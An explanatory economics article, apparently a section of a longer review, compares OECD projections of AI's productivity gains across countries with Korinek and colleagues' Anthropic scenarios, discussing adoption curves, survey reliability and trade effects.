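The OECD model covers a fixed set of sectors doing existing kinds of work, and its most important omission may be AI's effect on research. Baily, Byrne, Kane and Soto, in another paper at the American Economic Association session, compare three inventions. The light bulb raised output per hour as it spread, but growth slowed again once everyone had one. The electric dynamo led to a long series of further inventions. The microscope made research itself more productive. They conclude that generative AI has characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope. In the OECD calculation, AI resembles the light bulb, because the gain from each task is fixed and AI stops adding to growth when adoption ends.

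*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) separates the part of the economy that produces new ideas from the part that uses them. The conference abstract gives central estimates that AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. The American figure is slightly above the OECD's 2024 range of 0.4–0.9 points.

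They also argue that the effect is already visible, because software and software research contributed half of the 2% average annual growth in American labour productivity from 2017 to 2024. This is good evidence that software matters, but much of that contribution had nothing to do with AI, especially in the earlier years.

Besides new tasks and business models, the model leaves out AI that could match people at all cognitive tasks. Such AI could do whole jobs without a person, and firms could run as many copies as their computing power allowed, so a 30% saving on selected tasks poorly describes its potential effect.

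In the model, workers either find new jobs at once or stay where they are, so nobody is unemployed. If AI instead put many people out of work for long periods, output per hour could rise quickly while total output rose much less.

The uncounted cost of producing AI includes whatever its engineers and power stations would otherwise have made.

### Anthropic's scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) include several of these missing channels in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which they wrote for the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes the Claude models. They too start from the share of tasks AI affects, how widely people use it and how much it helps with each task. They then add AI that replaces workers, new tasks for people, faster research and a labour market in which displaced workers have to search for jobs. They don't assign probabilities to their scenarios,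 which run to 2030.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Equivalent per year, over four to five years |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | 0.3–0.4 points |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 1.6–2.0 points |
| Extreme | 32% higher | 5.7–7.2 points |

Korinek and colleagues say the modest scenario is of the same order as the OECD's figures. It raises unemployment by only 0.1 percentage points. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other occupations are 34% higher. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%.

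Faster research explains little of the difference between the scenarios. It raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 in all of them, because research still depends on physical tasks that AI does not speed up. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, since they leave out some ways research and automation could accelerate each other. The effect could also be much larger over the OECD's ten-year horizon, because new ideas accumulate.

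Low substitutability doesn't explain the difference either. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 in all three scenarios. This elasticity differs from the OECD's elasticity between sectors but limits growth in a similar way, because work that AI cannot do becomes a bottleneck. Output still rises by 32% in the extreme scenario.

Most of the gap therefore comes from what AI can do and how much people use it. The OECD's own formula gives a TFP gain of about 21% if exposure is 55%, adoption is 60% and the task-level gain is 65% instead of 30%. Applying the 1.5 multiplier for investment gives 32%, the same as in the extreme scenario, although the OECD's calculation covers a decade and Anthropic's covers only the years to 2030.

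Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would help. Using the median answers, the model gives results close to the substantial scenario, with growth well above the OECD's range. Most respondents have no special knowledge of AI, so their answers are weak evidence about the future, but they do show that the OECD's assumptions are cautious even by the general public's standards.

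## Why the projected gains differ between countries

In the G7 paper of June 2025, Filippucci and colleagues estimate that AI could add 0.4–1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and the United Kingdom, but only 0.2–0.8 points in Italy and Japan. The table shows the lowest and highest G7 estimates in each scenario.

| Scenario | Lowest (Italy, Japan) | Highest (United States, United Kingdom) |
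|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption, baseline exposure | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Medium adoption, expanded exposure | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Fast adoption, expanded exposure | 0.8 | 1.3 |

AI would widen the existing gap in productivity growth between the United States and both Italy and Japan. According to the OECD, labour productivity grew by 2.2% in the United States in 2024 but fell by 1.4% in Italy and 1.3% in Japan. It also fell by 0.7% in the United Kingdom, so the gains estimated for that country would be a sharp change from its recent experience.

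These figures appear to be weighted sums of the sector gains, calculated without the full multi-sector model used in *Miracle or Myth?*. In a policy brief on the G7 paper, Filippucci and colleagues describe them as the product of task-level gain, exposure and adoption, and don't mention such a model. The simpler method probably makes little difference to the comparison between countries, because the Baumol effect is tiny at gains of this size unless demand is very rigid.

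### Sector mix and adoption

The task-level gain is 30% in every country, so the projected gains can differ only because of exposure and adoption. Exposure depends mainly on how much of the economy is in the five sectors where AI can speed up the most tasks: IT services, telecommunications, publishing and media, finance, and professional services. These sectors make up about 25% of the economy in the United States and 23% in the United Kingdom, but only about 15% in Japan, Italy and Germany.

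The difference in the five sectors' share of the economy explains only a small part of the gap between America's and Japan's projected gains. Suppose AI could speed up 80% of tasks in those sectors and only 30% everywhere else, which exaggerates the contrast. Average exposure would be 42.5% in an economy like America's, where the five sectors make up 25% (0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 30%), and 37.5% in one like Japan's, where they make up 15%. With equal adoption, Japan's gain would be only 12% smaller than America's, but in the medium scenario it is about half as large.

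Most of the gap must therefore come from adoption. Depending on the scenario, Filippucci and colleagues expect 30% to 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany to use AI in their core business by 2034, compared with 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan.

In the 2026 trade paper, Filippucci and colleagues separate the effects of AI adoption and sector mix for a wider group of countries. In their medium scenario, AI adds between about 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. They then assume that every country has the US adoption rate in each sector but keeps its own sector mix. This raises the lowest gains from about 0.1 to about 0.7 points, closing two thirds of the gap with the highest.

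The computer boom of the 1990s followed a similar pattern. Europe gained much less from it than the United States, and economists who studied the difference attributed it to slower adoption, including in services such as retail.

### How a small gap in adoption grows

Filippucci and colleagues assume that AI adoption follows the same S-shaped curve in every country, and that countries differ only in how far along the curve they are. In 2024 about 6% of American firms and 1% of Chilean firms used AI in their core business. On the fast path, the economists project that adoption will rise over ten years by 57 percentage points in the United States and 28 points in Chile. The table extends their curve by another five years.

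| Years after 2024 | United States | Chile | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 1% | 5 |
| 5 | 28% | 6% | 22 |
| 10 | 63% | 29% | 34 |
| 15 | 77% | 64% | 13 |

Chile's adoption stays about five years behind that of the United States. The gap is a few percentage points early on and grows to more than 30 in the steep middle of the curve. It then narrows as the United States approaches the 80% ceiling, and after 20 years it is under 3 points.

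On this path, the gap between countries is widest after about nine years, near the end of a ten-year projection. Much of the projected gap arises because some countries gain later, and a 20-year projection with the same assumptions would show a much smaller difference in productivity levels.

Countries may not all follow the same adoption curve, though. Filippucci and colleagues note that latecomers could catch up faster by learning from others or stay behind because today's obstacles persist, and they assume that these possibilities cancel out. If poor digital infrastructure or a shortage of skilled workers keeps a country's adoption ceiling well below 80%, its gap with the leading countries will not close.

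### How reliable the adoption figures are

The projections need accurate figures for current AI adoption because small differences in the starting point grow so much, but national statistical offices collect these figures in different ways. The American survey covers the past two weeks or six months, while the European one covers the "current situation". Only the United States and Canada include firms with fewer than ten workers, so the economists adjust those two countries' figures to match the rest.

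Whether Europe or the United States leads in AI use depends on how use is defined. According to Filippucci and colleagues, about 14% of European firms used AI for some purpose in 2024, compared with 9% of American firms. But only 3% of European firms used it in their core business, compared with 4% of American firms.

Firm size probably explains part of this reversal. Leaving out the smallest firms raises the share of American firms using AI in their core business from 4% to about 6%. If the share using AI at all rose in the same proportion, it would reach about 14%, the same as in Europe, but American firms would be twice as likely as European ones to use AI in their core business. This difference could be real, or firms could be responding to differences in how the questions were worded. On the fast adoption path, starting from 3% instead of 6% lowers adoption after ten years from 63% to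 51%.

For the United Kingdom and Japan, the economists had no comparable survey of core use, so they predicted adoption from each country's digital infrastructure, skills and sector mix. The G7 paper's conclusions about the United Kingdom, one of its two highest-gaining countries, and Japan, one of its two lowest, therefore depend on these predictions. British surveys are little help in checking the UK prediction because their results vary widely. The G7's *SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) puts AI use among small and medium-sized British firms at anywhere from 8–10% to 23–26%, depending on the survey method.

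Counting every firm equally may also exaggerate the gap between countries. *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, the edition of the same document from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), reports that larger firms are 4.7 times as likely as smaller ones to use AI in Italy and 3.9 times in France, but only 1.7 times in the United States. Since larger firms produce more, AI probably reaches more of the Italian economy than the share of Italian firms using it suggests.

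The trade paper uses adoption rates for 76 countries, but only about 30 have usable surveys. Filippucci and colleagues used those 30 or so to estimate how adoption varies with income, internet use, business research spending, education and the number of data centres, then used that relationship to predict adoption in the rest. For countries with a survey, they averaged its figure with the prediction to reduce measurement error. Only business research spending is a statistically significant predictor on its own, although the five are significant together.

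The method works worst for countries that differ from those with survey data. For India, it predicts that 0.04% of firms use AI in their core business. But surveys by IBM, McKinsey and the Japanese government suggest that adoption in China and India is about 50% higher than in the United States, which would mean a rate of about 9.3%. On the fast path, starting from 0.04% leads to about 2% adoption in 2034, while starting from 9.3% leads to nearly 70%.

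The paper presents both cases but mostly discusses the higher one. The higher case is not clearly the better choice, because the surveys behind it measure looser kinds of AI use and may reach mainly firms already interested in AI. The results for China and India are best read as illustrations of what would happen if adoption there were high.

The estimates for Latin America have a similar problem. The estimate that 0.2% of Mexican firms use AI in their core business comes entirely from the prediction. An OECD employer survey found that AI use in Mexico, Colombia and Costa Rica was much closer to the level in the United States. Filippucci and colleagues would expect higher figures from that survey because it took place online, left out agriculture and counted any use in the past two years. The survey's level should therefore be treated with caution, but this doesn't confirm a figure as low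 as 0.2%.

### What international trade changes

Until 2026, the OECD estimates attributed each country's gain to its own use of AI. But a Mexican company can also benefit when the American software it buys becomes cheaper, and a British bank can lose customers when foreign banks cut their fees. *AI Meets Trade* adds these effects with a model of 76 countries and 45 sectors, in which firms and households buy across borders.

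The calculation starts with the productivity gain in each sector of each country, which lowers the sector's prices. It assumes that buyers switch more readily between two countries' versions of a product than between different products, and that workers can move between sectors within a country but equipment and buildings cannot. The result is the change in national income per person, adjusted for the cost of living.

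In the medium scenario, Filippucci and colleagues find that AI adds 0.1–0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person across OECD countries. The next table gives the range from the slow to the fast scenario for selected countries.

| Countries | Points a year, slow to fast adoption |
|---|---|
| Luxembourg, Switzerland, United States | 0.4–1.2 |
| China and India, if adoption is already high | 0.4–1.0 |
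| Indonesia, South Africa | 0.05–0.25 |
| Mexico, Colombia | 0.03–0.2 |

The trade paper leaves out the gains from firms that already used AI in 2024, so its figures are not directly comparable with the G7 results. On the fast path, it counts 57 percentage points of American adoption instead of 63. Scaling down the G7 paper's 1.3 points in that proportion gives 1.2, the trade paper's figure for the highest-gaining countries. Leaving out existing users hardly affects Mexico, where current adoption is close to zero, so it slightly narrows the gap between leaders and latecomers.

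Cheaper imports account for much of the projected gain in countries that adopt AI slowly, up to half in Central and Eastern Europe and more than half in some Latin American countries. In absolute terms, the benefit from cheaper imports is largest in very open economies such as Ireland and Luxembourg, which import a lot of IT and professional services.

### A country that does not adopt AI

In the model, OECD countries typically gain little from the lower prices that result when other countries adopt AI if they don't adopt it themselves. Filippucci and colleagues ran the model once for each country, with AI adoption everywhere else and none at home. The median OECD country gained 0.03 percentage points a year.

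The gain is so small because lower export prices offset most of the benefit of cheaper imports. Suppose a country spends 30% of its income on imports and earns 30% from exports, and AI abroad makes its imports 5% cheaper. The cost of living falls by 1.5%. But foreign competitors have also cut the prices of the things this country sells, and if its exporters have to cut their own prices by 4% to keep their customers, national income falls by 1.2%. People end up only 0.3% better off, or 0.03 points a year over a decade.

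The loss of competitiveness is greatest where exports are concentrated in the sectors that AI changes most, or where buyers can easily switch supplier. In the United Kingdom, which exports a lot of financial services, and Israel, which exports IT services, it lowers annual productivity growth by about 0.2 percentage points, or about a quarter of what these countries gain in the medium scenario, when they adopt AI along with everyone else. Losses are also large in Norway, Australia and Saudi Arabia, because they export oil or ore, which differs little between suppliers.

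The experiment describes an extreme case, since no OECD country is likely to go ten years without adopting AI at all. Filippucci and colleagues say that different assumptions about how easily buyers switch between suppliers could change the size of the effects but not the overall pattern. In the model, no new firms form and equipment does not move between sectors, so it may overstate the loss for a country that could build up other industries.

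The trade data come from 2019. Trade in digital services has probably grown since then, which would make both cheaper imports and lost competitiveness more important. Recent trade disputes have the opposite effect.

### Learning from trading partners

Trade could also speed up adoption itself. A retailer that buys from a logistics company using AI to manage stock may start to use similar software. Filippucci and colleagues represent this by adding a term to each sector's projected rise in adoption:

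extra adoption = β × Σ (share of inputs from each partner × partner's lead in adoption).

The sum includes only partners with higher adoption, and β sets how strongly firms learn from them. If a Mexican industry's American inputs were worth 20% of its output, and American adoption were 5.8 points higher, the United States would contribute 0.20 × 5.8 × β = 1.16β points.

Nobody has measured β for AI. A value that matches how patented inventions spread between countries produces modest extra gains. A value about six times as large triples Mexico's gain, raises those of Chile, Costa Rica and Colombia by 40% to 90%, and raises those of Greece and several Central and Eastern European countries by 30% to 40%.

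The economists chose the stronger value so that adoption in the four Latin American countries would rise as much as in the EU countries that benefit least from AI. It is therefore not an independent estimate, but it is a useful upper case. Even with this value, the ranking of countries hardly changes. Mexico's medium-scenario gain is roughly 0.1 points, and even if tripled it would be only about a third of the American gain.

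### Low-income countries

The gap may be wider still for countries outside the OECD and G20. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025) examines low-income and lower-middle-income countries but calculates few new estimates. It cites OECD projections of only 0.05–0.3 percentage points a year for economies where conditions for adopting AI are weak.

Farming and low-skill services make up much of the economy in poorer countries, which limits their exposure to AI. The cost of AI tools relative to income and a lack of electricity, internet access or literacy also hinder adoption. Chaar and colleagues find no clear evidence that the productivity gain from using AI on a single task differs between rich and poor countries.

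The International Monetary Fund estimated that AI might contribute about half as much in low-income countries as in advanced economies. This may be too optimistic, because it assumes that adoption follows general measures of a country's readiness for AI. A modest shortfall in digital skills might slow adoption, whereas a lack of electricity prevents it. ChatGPT use per person in low-income countries is about a tenth of that in high-income countries.

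Poorer countries have younger workforces, which may adopt AI more readily, and they could learn from richer trading partners. Many also went straight to mobile phones without first building landline networks. Chaar and colleagues find that this kind of leap happened in communications but not in advanced production automation, which is probably closer to what firms need to do to use AI in their core business.
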